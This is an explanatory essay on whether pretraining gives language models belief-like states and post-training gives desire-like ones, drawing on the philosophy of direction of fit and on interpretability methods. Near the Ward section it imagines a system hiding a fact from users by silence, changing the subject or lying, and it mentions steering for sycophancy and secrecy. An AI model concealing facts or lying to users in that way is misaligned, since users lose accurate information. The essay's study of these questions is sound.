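# Direction of fit and the line between world models and policies in language models

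## Beliefs, desires and the two stages of training

Direction of fit is a philosopher's term for a difference between beliefs and desires. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief is at fault, but if the world doesn't match a desire, the thing to change is the world. The distinction is relevant to large language models because developers train them in two stages, first to predict text and then to behave in ways that people approve of. The first stage may seem to give a model something like beliefs, and the second something like desires.

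The standard illustration of direction of fit comes from *Intention* (1957), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the man has "butter" on his list and buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd to correct this by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should correct it by changing the word.

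In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), a classification of kinds of speech, John Searle retold Anscombe's story of the two lists and called the difference between them one of direction of fit. Statements and descriptions have a word-to-world direction, because the speaker should make the words match the facts. Requests, commands and promises have a world-to-word direction, because somebody should make the facts match the words. Philosophers later applied the idea to states of mind and often credited Anscombe with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* objects that her passage does not mention beliefs or desires. On its reading, she was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it correctly and by intentionally doing it.

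The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Attitudes* sets out the version of the distinction that philosophers now use. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, meaning that it is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be and false otherwise. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, meaning that it is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants. Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, puts the contrast in terms of which side is under pressure to change. Someone who believes that the bakery is open and finds the door locked ought to give up the belief, but someone who wants the bakery to be open can go on wanting it. Philosophers disagree about how to make the distinction exact, but this rough version is enough to state the question about language models.

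According to *Direction of Fit* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, some philosophers have also hoped to use the distinction to support David Hume's claim that no belief, even one about what it would be right to do, can move a person to act without a desire. On that view, a system with only mind-to-world states could represent the world very accurately but would have no tendency to act.

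### From random numbers to an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters or weights, usually billions of them. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Developers start with random parameters, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so these probabilities are useless at first. They then train the network on an enormous collection of text. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This process, called pretraining, produces a base model.

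Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why next-token prediction teaches a network much more than word order. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, continuing it accurately requires some grasp of long multiplication. Continuing the record of a chess game requires knowing the rules of chess. They also describe a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. A good continuation depends on keeping track of what each of them knows and wants.

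A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Users can get answers from it by formatting the input as a conversation with a helpful assistant; Marks and colleagues mention an early experiment in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. To make a dependable assistant, developers use post-training, which covers all the training after the base model. It usually begins with imitation, in which developers collect good answers to many requests and train the model to predict those answers token by token, by the same method as in pretraining.

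In preference training, which comes next, the model learns from judgements about answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

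The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantities for each step in making a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

| Step | Amount | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages, scientific papers and other existing text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Text selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, with some instructions and reasoning traces |
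| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | A mix that includes very long documents |
| Imitation | about 2.3 million examples | Requests with worked answers, mostly from other models |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | A better and a worse answer to the same request |
| Reinforcement learning | roughly 100,000 prompts | Rewards from automatic checkers and from a language model acting as judge |

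The steps that produce the base model took about 47 days and the rest about nine. The recipe also shows that the boundary between the stages is less clean than the outline suggests. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining to prepare the base model for what follows. To improve reasoning, they also built 200,000 pairs of answers by taking the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family, without asking people which they preferred. In the mathematical part of the reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the answer matches the known correct one. So a good part of this post-training pushes the model towards being right, which counts against describing post-training as a source of desires only.

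### World models and policies

The two halves of the distinction have rough counterparts in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A world model is whatever in a system represents how things are and what would follow from what. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) traces the term "world model" to systems that learn from observed events to predict future states and rewards, and can then plan using those predictions.

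*From Tokens to States* (2026) formally defines a world model as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting distribution ρ₀ and a transition function T, which takes a state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state. A system with a good T can simulate a course of action before taking it. The policy, usually written π, is a separate object that chooses the actions.

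In a language model, the same probabilities reflect the world model and serve as the policy. If the state is the text so far and the action is the choice of the next token, the transition between states is trivial, because adding the token "butter" to a sentence always gives that sentence with "butter" on the end. Whatever the network has learned about butter, shops or long multiplication must therefore show up in the probabilities it gives to the next token. These probabilities draw on a world model when we read them as a forecast of how the text will continue, and they are a policy when we read them as a rule for what to write. *From Tokens to States* accordingly describes a language model as both a simulator and an agent.

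For example, a transcript of someone working at a computer's command line might contain a command to list the files in a folder, followed by the file names. A network that predicts the file names is forecasting how the computer responds to an action, as a world model does. A network that predicts the next command is estimating what the person will do, and if a developer connects its output to a real computer, that prediction becomes an action. The same parameters can make both kinds of prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained specifically to predict the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action, in seven domains that include web search and the command line. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) concludes that world modelling and policy learning are distinct capabilities but do not need separate models.

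Anscombe's shopping list example is harder to apply here. Her shopper and detective had separate lists, and anyone could tell whose was whose, but a language model has a single set of parameters, and nothing in them is labelled as a record or an order.

### How researchers look inside

Experimenters look beyond the single output by studying what the network computes between input and output. As a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with each new input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

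A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the network many true and false statements and records a list of activations h for each. The researcher then looks for weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones, where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the probe also correctly sorts statements that were not used to build it, the activations carry information about truth in a simple form, and the line along which the true and false cases differ is a truth direction. This result does not show whether the network itself uses the information.

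Steering addresses that gap by changing the model's activations while it runs. The experimenter either adds a direction v, so that h becomes h + αv with α setting the strength, or removes the direction. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the direction has some causal influence on it. Marks and colleagues cite a case in which researchers boosted internal features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm, and the assistant began to behave accordingly. The traits in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) include some named as beliefs, such as "believes-life-has-no-meaning", and others named as desires, such as "desire-for-acquiring-power". The experimenters chose these names, and the study applies the same kinds of intervention to both groups.

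Fine-tuning, unlike steering, changes a model's parameters. It is any further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than pretraining used. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as a way to adapt a model while still drawing on the general knowledge from pretraining, but warns that tuning a model on highly specialised tasks reduces its flexibility. Post-training is fine-tuning on a large scale. Experimenters also fine-tune models on small, unusual sets of examples to see what else changes.

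Researchers can apply all these methods to the same model before and after post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. For three of the base models, it could also follow the change step by step, because the developers had released a copy after each stage. One of these, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, is the starting point for three lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without any imitation first.

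### The simple proposal

The simple proposal is that pretraining gives a language model its beliefs and post-training gives it its desires. The case for it starts from the feedback. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the training program corrects the model's predictions to match it, so the base model is in the detective's position. In preference training, there is no existing text to match. As *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out, evaluators may rate answers for how helpful, honest and harmless they are, which are standards for what an answer should be like. The finished model produces answers that meet these standards, much as the shopper fills a basket to match a list someone else wrote.

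The comparison needs qualification, because both stages of training change the network and leave the target fixed. If direction of fit depends on which side changes during training, post-training looks as much like the detective's work as pretraining does. A defender of the proposal has to look at what the resulting states do after training, when the model produces answers or takes actions.

Some philosophers would nearly reverse the proposal. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that a base model represents the world, but deny that this is enough for belief. A false belief is defective, whatever its other benefits. The internal states of a purely pretrained model are judged by how much they help to predict the training text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective merely for being false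 if it predicted the text better. Post-training can change this standard. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that these states can thereby become beliefs. On this account, a language model may have no beliefs before post-training.

Marks and colleagues instead think that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals together, as traits of the character. Anthropic, where they work, leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals of its own beyond producing plausible text.

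Two practical questions depend on who is right. The first is whether editing a model's values corrupts its beliefs. Developers routinely edit values by training models to refuse some requests, to be courteous, or to avoid prejudice. If beliefs and desires sit in separable parts of the network, a developer could do this without changing the model's estimates of fact. If the same parameters carry both, training a model in how people should be treated might also unintentionally change what it reports about how they are treated.

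The other question is whether a model can represent the world accurately while acting on different norms. It helps to separate descriptive claims, about how things are or are likely to be, from normative claims, about how they should be. An employer might want a model that correctly estimates how often recruiters reject applicants over sixty because of their age, but that gives those applicants a fair hearing when it sorts applications itself. People routinely do both. But a base model learned its facts about recruiters by learning to continue text the way recruiters and others write it, so the accurate forecast and the unwanted behaviour start out as the same set of probabilities.

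## Rival accounts of what makes a state a belief or a desire

Whether one set of probabilities can carry both a belief and a desire depends on what makes a state one or the other. The rough version of the distinction doesn't settle this, because "a belief should change to match the world" might describe how beliefs behave or set a standard they can fail to meet. Philosophers have developed both readings. Others start from what a state does in the system that contains it, which makes their accounts easier to apply to animals and machines.

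### How a state reacts to contrary evidence

Michael Smith proposed the best-known descriptive account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On this account, a belief that p, where p is any claim, tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and move the person to bring p about. For example, someone who believes there is milk in the fridge usually stops believing it on seeing an empty shelf, but someone who wants there to be milk in the fridge goes on wanting it and may walk to the shop.

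The account appeals to people who study brains or machines because it involves only causes and effects, so an experimenter could apply it without first deciding what any state ought to do.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the direction-of-fit account is circular or gives the wrong answers. A fact can't remove a belief unless the person registers the fact, so the account needs a second state that does this. If that state is a belief that not-p, the account explains belief in terms of belief. "Perceiving that the road is wet" has the same problem, because nobody perceives that the road is wet without believing it. Smith's wording, "a perception with the content that not p", avoids the circularity because it covers cases in which things merely look that way.

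But people don't tend to give up a belief because of an appearance they distrust. Experienced drivers often see what look like puddles on the road on a hot day, with no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could add that the person must treat the appearance as evidence, but Sobel and Copp reply that judging something to be evidence is itself a belief, which makes the account circular again.

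They also try leaving the second state unspecified, so that any state with the content not-p counts. This version classifies too many states as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit it, and a settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to drive out a desire to see it, but neither the intention nor the desire to see Paris is a belief.

Some of their counterexamples are beliefs that appearances don't weaken. Fred remains sure that it won't rain, though he agrees that the enormous black clouds make it look as if it will. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could tend to undermine his belief. Another counterexample is a desire that fades in the way Smith says a belief should. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. She really does want them to win, but her desire fades when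 she sees them losing.

Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds a more serious case from the economist Amartya Sen. Women in India typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, though they appeared no healthier to an outside observer. Sen suggested that the women had grown content with relatively poor health because they knew care was less available to them. Law concludes that they stopped wanting good care once they saw they would not get it. The ratings alone don't prove this, since the women may have lowered their standard for "good health" while still wanting better care. But people do stop wanting some things they see they can't have, and Smith's account has no obvious place for this.

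Smith's defenders can point out that he was describing tendencies, which can be blocked. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, but not in water already saturated with sugar. Fred's belief may have the right tendency, with something blocking it. Law answers with a classroom example. A teacher draws two parallel lines, measures them to make sure they are equal, and then adds the marks at the ends that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but the teacher still believes they are equal, and we have no reason to think this belief has any tendency to disappear. A defender could reply that the measurement blocks the tendency, but it could do so only by giving the teacher grounds to distrust the appearance, so this defence also relies on what the teacher believes.

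Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, also points out a structural problem, which is that Smith's descriptions of belief and desire aren't mirror images. Smith gives belief one property, a tendency to disappear on a contrary perception, but gives desire two, a tendency to persist and a tendency to move its owner to act. The account doesn't rule out a state that moves its owner to act yet tends to disappear on a contrary perception, a hypothetical mixture that philosophers call a "besire".

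Smith himself wrote in a footnote that it would be better to speak directly about patterns of dispositions. Sobel and Copp hold a similar view. They allow that beliefs and desires may play different roles, but expect them to differ in many roles at once, including the inferences each takes part in. If they are right, no single experiment on how a state reacts to evidence can settle whether it is a belief or a desire.

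### What a state ought to do

In *Direction of Fit* (1992), Lloyd Humberstone tried to explain the two directions by second-order intentions, which are intentions about one's own beliefs and desires. Frost sets out the proposal in two formulas, where B means "believes", W means "wants", ¬ means "not" and the stroke means "given that":

- Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p). The person intends not to believe p, given that p is false.
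- Desire: Intend(p / Wp). The person intends that p should come about, given that they want it.

The second formula is too strong. Someone who has quit smoking may badly want a cigarette without intending to smoke one. Humberstone conceded that "intend" was the wrong word but did not supply a better one. The proposal also explains both directions of fit in terms of intention, a state that already has one of them. Finally, a dog that believes there is food in its bowl would need an intention about its own beliefs, and so would any machine to which we wanted to apply the distinction.

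Other philosophers hold that the norm lies outside the person's mind. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to the one usually raised against Smith's, and that we should understand direction of fit in normative terms. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also recommends a normative account, in reply to Sobel and Copp, but warns followers of Hume that followers of Kant could accept it too. Followers of Hume wanted the distinction to support their view that beliefs alone can't motivate, which followers of Kant reject.

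Stubborn beliefs are less of a problem for a normative account, because Fred can fail to give up his belief about the rain even though he ought to. The norm needs careful wording, though, because the teacher who has measured the lines ought to ignore how they look. Law's version, that we should proportion our beliefs to the evidence, is sensible but familiar.

Sobel and Copp have two objections to normative accounts in general. On one such account, a belief that p is a state a person ought to hold only if p is true, while a desire that p can be proper even when p is false. They object first that this assumes beliefs can be true whereas desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference the account was supposed to explain. They also think that normative accounts get the order of explanation backwards. On their view, different norms apply to beliefs and desires because the two already differ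 in some other respect, just as murder is wrong because of facts about what kind of killing it is. This matters in practice for neural networks, because an experimenter who finds a pattern of activations can't tell which norm applies to it without first finding out what it does.

Frost goes further and calls the idea of direction of fit hopeless. If the two directions really are opposites, one relation, "ought to fit", should hold from mind to world for beliefs and from world to mind for desires. Frost asks what sort of "ought" this could be. It can't be moral, because there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit someone who wants to commit murder out of curiosity. It can't concern what would be good for the person, because a false belief is still mistaken, however wonderful it may be to have. The most plausible candidate is a bare standard of correctness, but even this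 applies unevenly. Every belief is either true or false, but the standard doesn't always have an action to apply to. In Anscombe's example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to call incorrect.

Frost thinks that Anscombe herself was comparing a kind of state, belief, with a kind of event, performance. Both can be mistaken, as a performance is when a shopper picks up margarine instead of the butter on his list. This reading fits her story of the shopper and the detective better than the usual one, since the shopper's mistake is in what he does, not in what he wants. The story can also be read as contrasting two kinds of reasoning, one from particular purchases to a record and the other from a general instruction to particular purchases, each of which can go wrong in its own way. This contrast helps explain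 how finding out differs from deciding, but it doesn't define belief or desire.

Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, tries to preserve the notion of direction of fit by separating it from the question of when a state should change. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument, or fantasises, that the office door is shut needn't stop on finding it open. Yet assuming and fantasising seem to belong with belief, because both represent something as being so. Archer argues that all three have the same direction of fit, but that belief should change in such a case because, unlike the other two, it aims at truth.

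On Archer's account, belief-like states share a role in inference. From "the office door is shut" and "if the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. That conclusion does not follow if we replace the first statement with the order "Shut the office door!" Archer's two-content analysis distinguishes two contents. The first is the bare proposition that the statement and the order share, here that the door is shut. The second combines the proposition with the way someone holds it or puts it forward. A state is belief-like if this combination can be true or false, and desire-like if it works like an order. Such inferences don't require belief, since a fan at a convention who is pretending to be Harry Potter can validly infer "Voldemort killed my parents" without believing it.

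This correction is useful, particularly for systems that write fiction and play roles, because it allows a state to be descriptive without being a belief. It works less well as a definition, because orders can also form inferences. In "Fight or surrender! Don't surrender! So fight!", satisfying the first two orders guarantees satisfying the third. So we must know whether an inference preserves truth or satisfaction before we can classify the states in it, and Sobel and Copp's complaint about normative accounts applies here too.

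Law's main objection is that even a successful normative account wouldn't distinguish beliefs from desires. Suppose someone offers you a lot of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. You ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because of the money. These two oughts don't contradict each other, since one concerns evidence and the other concerns your interests. Beliefs are typically subject to norms of evidence, and desires to norms of prudence and morality, but Law sees no reason why a single state couldn't be subject to both.

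### States that face both ways

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that such double states are common, and names them after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her theory uses a biological idea of function, on which a thing's function is what things of its type have done that explains why the type keeps being reproduced. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about the condition it represents. It is descriptive if that condition has to hold for its users to do their jobs in the normal way.

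A hen's food call fits both definitions. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it is directive, with a content like "come here now and eat". Coming to the hen nourishes the chicks only if there is food there, so the call is also descriptive, with a content like "here's food now". Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to movement, without the chicks combining a belief about food with a desire to eat and working out what to do. She considers the honeybee's dance similar because it indicates both where the nectar is and where to fly.

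In her view these states are simpler than beliefs and desires, and probably older. An animal can't use a purely descriptive state or a goal until it can combine the two. That takes some capacity for inference, which a chick doesn't need in order to act on the simpler states.

Millikan also finds double states in people. An intention guides what someone does, and the same person can treat it as a fact about the future when making other plans. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and telling the child what to do. A chair who says "The meeting is adjourned" leads everyone both to expect the meeting to end and to end it. Millikan suggests that people grasp many social roles through thoughts about "what teachers do" or "what one does" that don't separate the description from the rule. Much of the text that language models learn from also combines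 the two.

*Against representations with two directions of fit* presents an argument that no representation can have both directions of fit. Suppose such a representation has the content that there are bananas in the basket, but there are none. The representation should change to match the basket, and the basket should change to match the representation. If both changes happen, the representation now has the content that there are no bananas in the basket, while the basket contains some. Both must change again, and so on forever.

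The argument doesn't apply to the hen's call, because its two contents are different. The same paper notes that Huw Price, and later Tenenbaum, argued in the debate about motivation that a belief that p might also be a desire for something else, q. Intentions are a harder case, because Millikan holds that their two contents are the same. But the regress only starts if a mismatch always requires both changes. Someone who notices that she hasn't yet posted a letter she intended to post can fix the mismatch just by posting it.

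Artiga raises a different objection in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, arguing that Millikan's theory makes every representation both descriptive and directive. On the theory, a representation always stands between a mechanism that produces it and one that uses it. The user has the function of doing something, and its success depends on some condition in the world, which gives the representation a descriptive content. The representation also has the function of getting the user to do that thing, which gives it a directive content. Both contents follow from the definition of a representation, so no representation could be purely descriptive or purely directive. Artiga argues that the theory therefore rules out beliefs and desires, even though Millikan wanted to explain how they grew out of simpler states.

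The natural reply is that a state is both descriptive and directive only if it is tightly connected to a particular response. Seeing a stick might lead a person to pick it up, step over it or ignore it, so on this view the perception doesn't direct anything. Artiga answers that, in Millikan's theory, a state has a definite descriptive content only if it has the function of helping to bring about some set of effects, and that set can be large. The perception then has the directive content "pick it up or step over it or ...", with a very long list of alternatives.

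Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that no such list would explain how a system succeeds, and that we should only attribute contents that do. One could also accept Artiga's conclusion and fault Millikan's account of content. The case for double states comes from creatures that respond flexibly to their surroundings without making inferences, and it doesn't depend on that account. This defence works better for hens and bees than for Millikan's claims about human intentions and social norms, because people clearly can distinguish what is done from what they should do.

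### One kind of state, revised more or less readily

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, begins with a single kind of state. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. Whether a state serves as a belief or a desire then depends on how readily the system revises it.

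Imagine a robot that is about to shake someone's hand. It predicts that its own hand will be at a height of η = 100 centimetres, but a sensor in its arm gives a reading of s = 70. Suppose the robot gives the prediction a weight of a and the sensor a weight of b. In a very simple version of the theory, it first forms a revised estimate m, which is the weighted average of the two:

m = (aη + bs) / (a + b)

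The robot then moves its arm to m. If the sensor has nine times the weight of the prediction, m is 73. The robot removes 27 of the 30 centimetres of mismatch by revising its estimate and the other three by moving. If the prediction has nine times the weight, m is 97, so the robot revises its estimate by three centimetres and raises its arm by 27. The same equation covers a belief that changes with the evidence and a desire that persists until the world has changed. A competent robot would use both settings at once, letting its camera correct its estimate of where the other person's hand is while keeping the prediction about its own hand nearly fixed.

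Resistance to revision can't be the whole difference. If the robot also refused to revise its estimate of where the other person's hand is, it would grasp at empty air. We would say it had a stubborn false belief, like Fred's about the rain, rather than a desire for the person to move. The difference is that the robot's motors can raise only its own arm.

Adding a causal link to action helps but isn't enough to distinguish desires from beliefs. Frost, criticising another causal account, gives the example of believing that a relationship isn't working, which can help to end the relationship even if the believer wants it to last. Some versions of active inference address this problem by distinguishing preferences from other predictions. This lets them explain action more fully, but they lose the simplicity of having only one kind of state.

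### Accounts that need no conscious subject

Shea's account covers states inside a system, such as a pattern of activity in one part of a brain. It doesn't cover conscious thought or ordinary beliefs and desires. Shea starts with outcomes that a system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Shea then asks how an internal state that carries information about some condition helps explain the system's success.

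- R is directive if R's *producing* C is part of the explanation.
- R is descriptive if C's *being the case* when R occurs is part of the explanation, in a way that doesn't depend on R's producing C.

A directive R is useful only if C does not already hold, whereas a descriptive R is useful only because C holds, or is likely to hold by the time the system acts.

A correlation between R and C isn't enough to tell these apart. A motor command to raise the right arm correlates strongly with the arm being up, and so does a signal from a sensor in the shoulder. A linear probe could read the arm's position from either. To classify the two signals, a researcher has to find out which one the system uses to move the arm and which it uses to track the arm's position.

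The motor command also has a second use. Raising an arm shifts the body's weight, and muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the person upright before any feedback from the arm has arrived. This is possible because the balancing system also receives the command and uses it as a sign that the arm will soon be up. The command is therefore directive for the arm muscles and descriptive for the balancing system. Shea counts this as a separate, descriptive role because the balancing would work just as well if the sign came from somewhere else.

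In other cases the same component changes roles over time. Each place cell in a rat's brain is active when the rat is in a particular spot. Shea supposes, for illustration, that after planning a route the rat activates the cell for the next spot and moves to reduce the difference between that cell's activity and the activity of the cell for its current spot. A cell that normally has the content "I am at this spot" would then have the content "move to this spot", though we couldn't detect the change by examining the cell alone.

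Many researchers have looked for a simpler way to tell descriptive states from directive ones, based on how tightly a state is connected to inputs and outputs. Descriptive states tend to depend closely on inputs and leave open what the system will do, while directive states tend to do the reverse. Shea accepts this as a tendency but not as a definition, because such a definition would miss the descriptive role of the motor command.

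Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when it is worth saying that a directive state represents anything. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to say that they represent an order to do so. The firing of a nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract, and Ward sees no need to add that the firing represents the command "contract". A simple causal story explains everything such states do, and Ward calls them triggers.

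Ward argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps plan movement, leads the animal to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object and the circumstances. Similarly, a cook who intends to get one last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying that the state represents the outcome explains why such different behaviours all lead to that outcome. The state must also contribute specifically to the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep the body balanced during every kind of action, but they don't represent "throw the ball" merely because throwing requires balance.

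Whether an internal state qualifies depends on how it contributes to behaviour. It isn't enough that the behaviour serves different purposes at different times. A bacterium's tail may move it towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another, but Ward doesn't think this shows that anything inside the bacterium represents either goal. A state that has only ever produced one behaviour still qualifies if it would have produced others in different circumstances, so an experimenter may have to create those circumstances to reveal the flexibility.

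Ward and Shea would disagree about some motor commands. If a command always produces exactly the same movement, it is a trigger by Ward's standard and a directive representation by Shea's. The philosopher Carolyn Price proposed a requirement similar to Ward's, and Shea objects that it leaves such commands out of the explanation of behaviour. Shea's broader category seems more useful for describing how a movement comes about, but Ward's stricter one is better suited to deciding whether a machine has a goal. A filter that deletes a banned word whenever it appears is a trigger. There would be much more reason to say that a system had the goal of concealment if it kept the same fact from its users by staying silent, changing the subject or giving a false answer, whichever worked at the time.

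Even this falls short of having desires in the human sense, because people can weigh their goals against each other and drop one that conflicts with the rest. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour unified in purpose, and that designers of AI agents will have to achieve this through architecture or training.

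### Three tests for any system

None of these accounts gives a definition that everyone accepts, but an experimenter can take three tests from them. A home heating system is a useful example because it has both a reading of the room's temperature, say 17 degrees, and a setting for the temperature its owner wants, say 20.

The first test is whether the state changes in response to contrary evidence, as beliefs usually do and desires usually don't. If someone opens a window, the thermostat's reading falls but its setting doesn't change. The evidence has to be of a kind that the system relies on elsewhere. Otherwise, a failure to respond shows only that the system ignored the evidence, as the driver ignores the apparent puddles. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, since some beliefs persist despite contrary evidence and some desires fade when they are hopeless.

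The second test is which kind of error calls for correcting the state. If a thermostat's reading disagrees with an accurate thermometer, someone should recalibrate the sensor. If the room is colder than the setting, the boiler should come on, and the setting needs correcting only if it is a bad temperature to want. This test is harder to apply to a learned state, because training changes the system whatever the error was. For instance, a chat model's habit of answering politely might be an accurate forecast of how assistants write or a way of meeting a standard for good answers.

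The third test is how the rest of the system uses the state. The heating system compares the two numbers and runs the boiler until the reading reaches the setting. If an engineer swapped the connections, the number that used to record the temperature would become the target, even though the number itself had not changed. A more complex system should be able to use a descriptive state as a premise for many different purposes, and a directive state should lead it to try another way to reach the target when the usual one is blocked.

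The tests can give different results for the same state. The hen's call counts as descriptive because it works only if there is food, and as directive because it gets the chicks to come. For the motor command, the result depends on whether the experimenter is studying the arm or the legs.

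## What prediction training and preference training fit a model to

Developers write down exactly what they train a language model for, which gives it an advantage as a test case over a hen's call or a motor command. Prediction training and preference training each have a formula, from which we can work out the probabilities that would give the best result. Those probabilities show what the training fits the model to, though a real network only approximates them.

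### What the prediction loss rewards

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The food was". A language model should spread its probability over next words such as "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". Suppose these three words follow the opening 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time in the training text. Each time the opening appears, the training program takes the probability q that the network gave to the word that came next and computes a loss of −log q. The loss is zero if q is 1, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The loss for a whole text is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

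If p(y) is how often the word y really follows and q(y) is the network's probability for it, the average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the next word is, and the network can't affect it. The second part, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It can't be negative, because log u is never greater than u − 1. Setting u = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over p gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0, with equality only when q and p are the same. So the loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

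In the example, a network that matches the frequencies has an average loss of 1.03. A network that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. One that overestimates the most common word, giving "delicious" 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, has an even higher loss of 1.26. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that this loss promotes calibration, meaning that words the network gives a 30 per cent probability come next about 30 per cent of the time in text like the training data.

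### A fit to text and its authors

The frequencies in the formula are of words, not facts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. If people write what they believe, the network with the lowest possible loss will repeat the misconception half the time, and training will not correct it. True continuations are often probable too, but *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out that their probability, not their truth, drives the changes to the parameters.

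People also write for many reasons besides describing the world. Advertisers exaggerate, suspects lie to the police, and etiquette writers tell people how to behave. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that there is no value-neutral base model to go back to, because pretraining already reflects the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its data.

A network can predict such mixed material much better if it can work out who is writing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) derives the size of this kind of benefit when a network is trained with an extra signal alongside the text. The signal lowers the smallest achievable loss by exactly the amount of information it gives about the coming text beyond what the earlier text reveals. An ordinary base model usually gets no author label, so it has to infer the author from the text.

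Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this inference with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of claims, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten claims that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, with nothing to indicate who wrote which. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and the other 36 per cent only with an author who believed both sets. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network produced A claims 89 per cent of the time, so the information about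 the author also affected what the network wrote.

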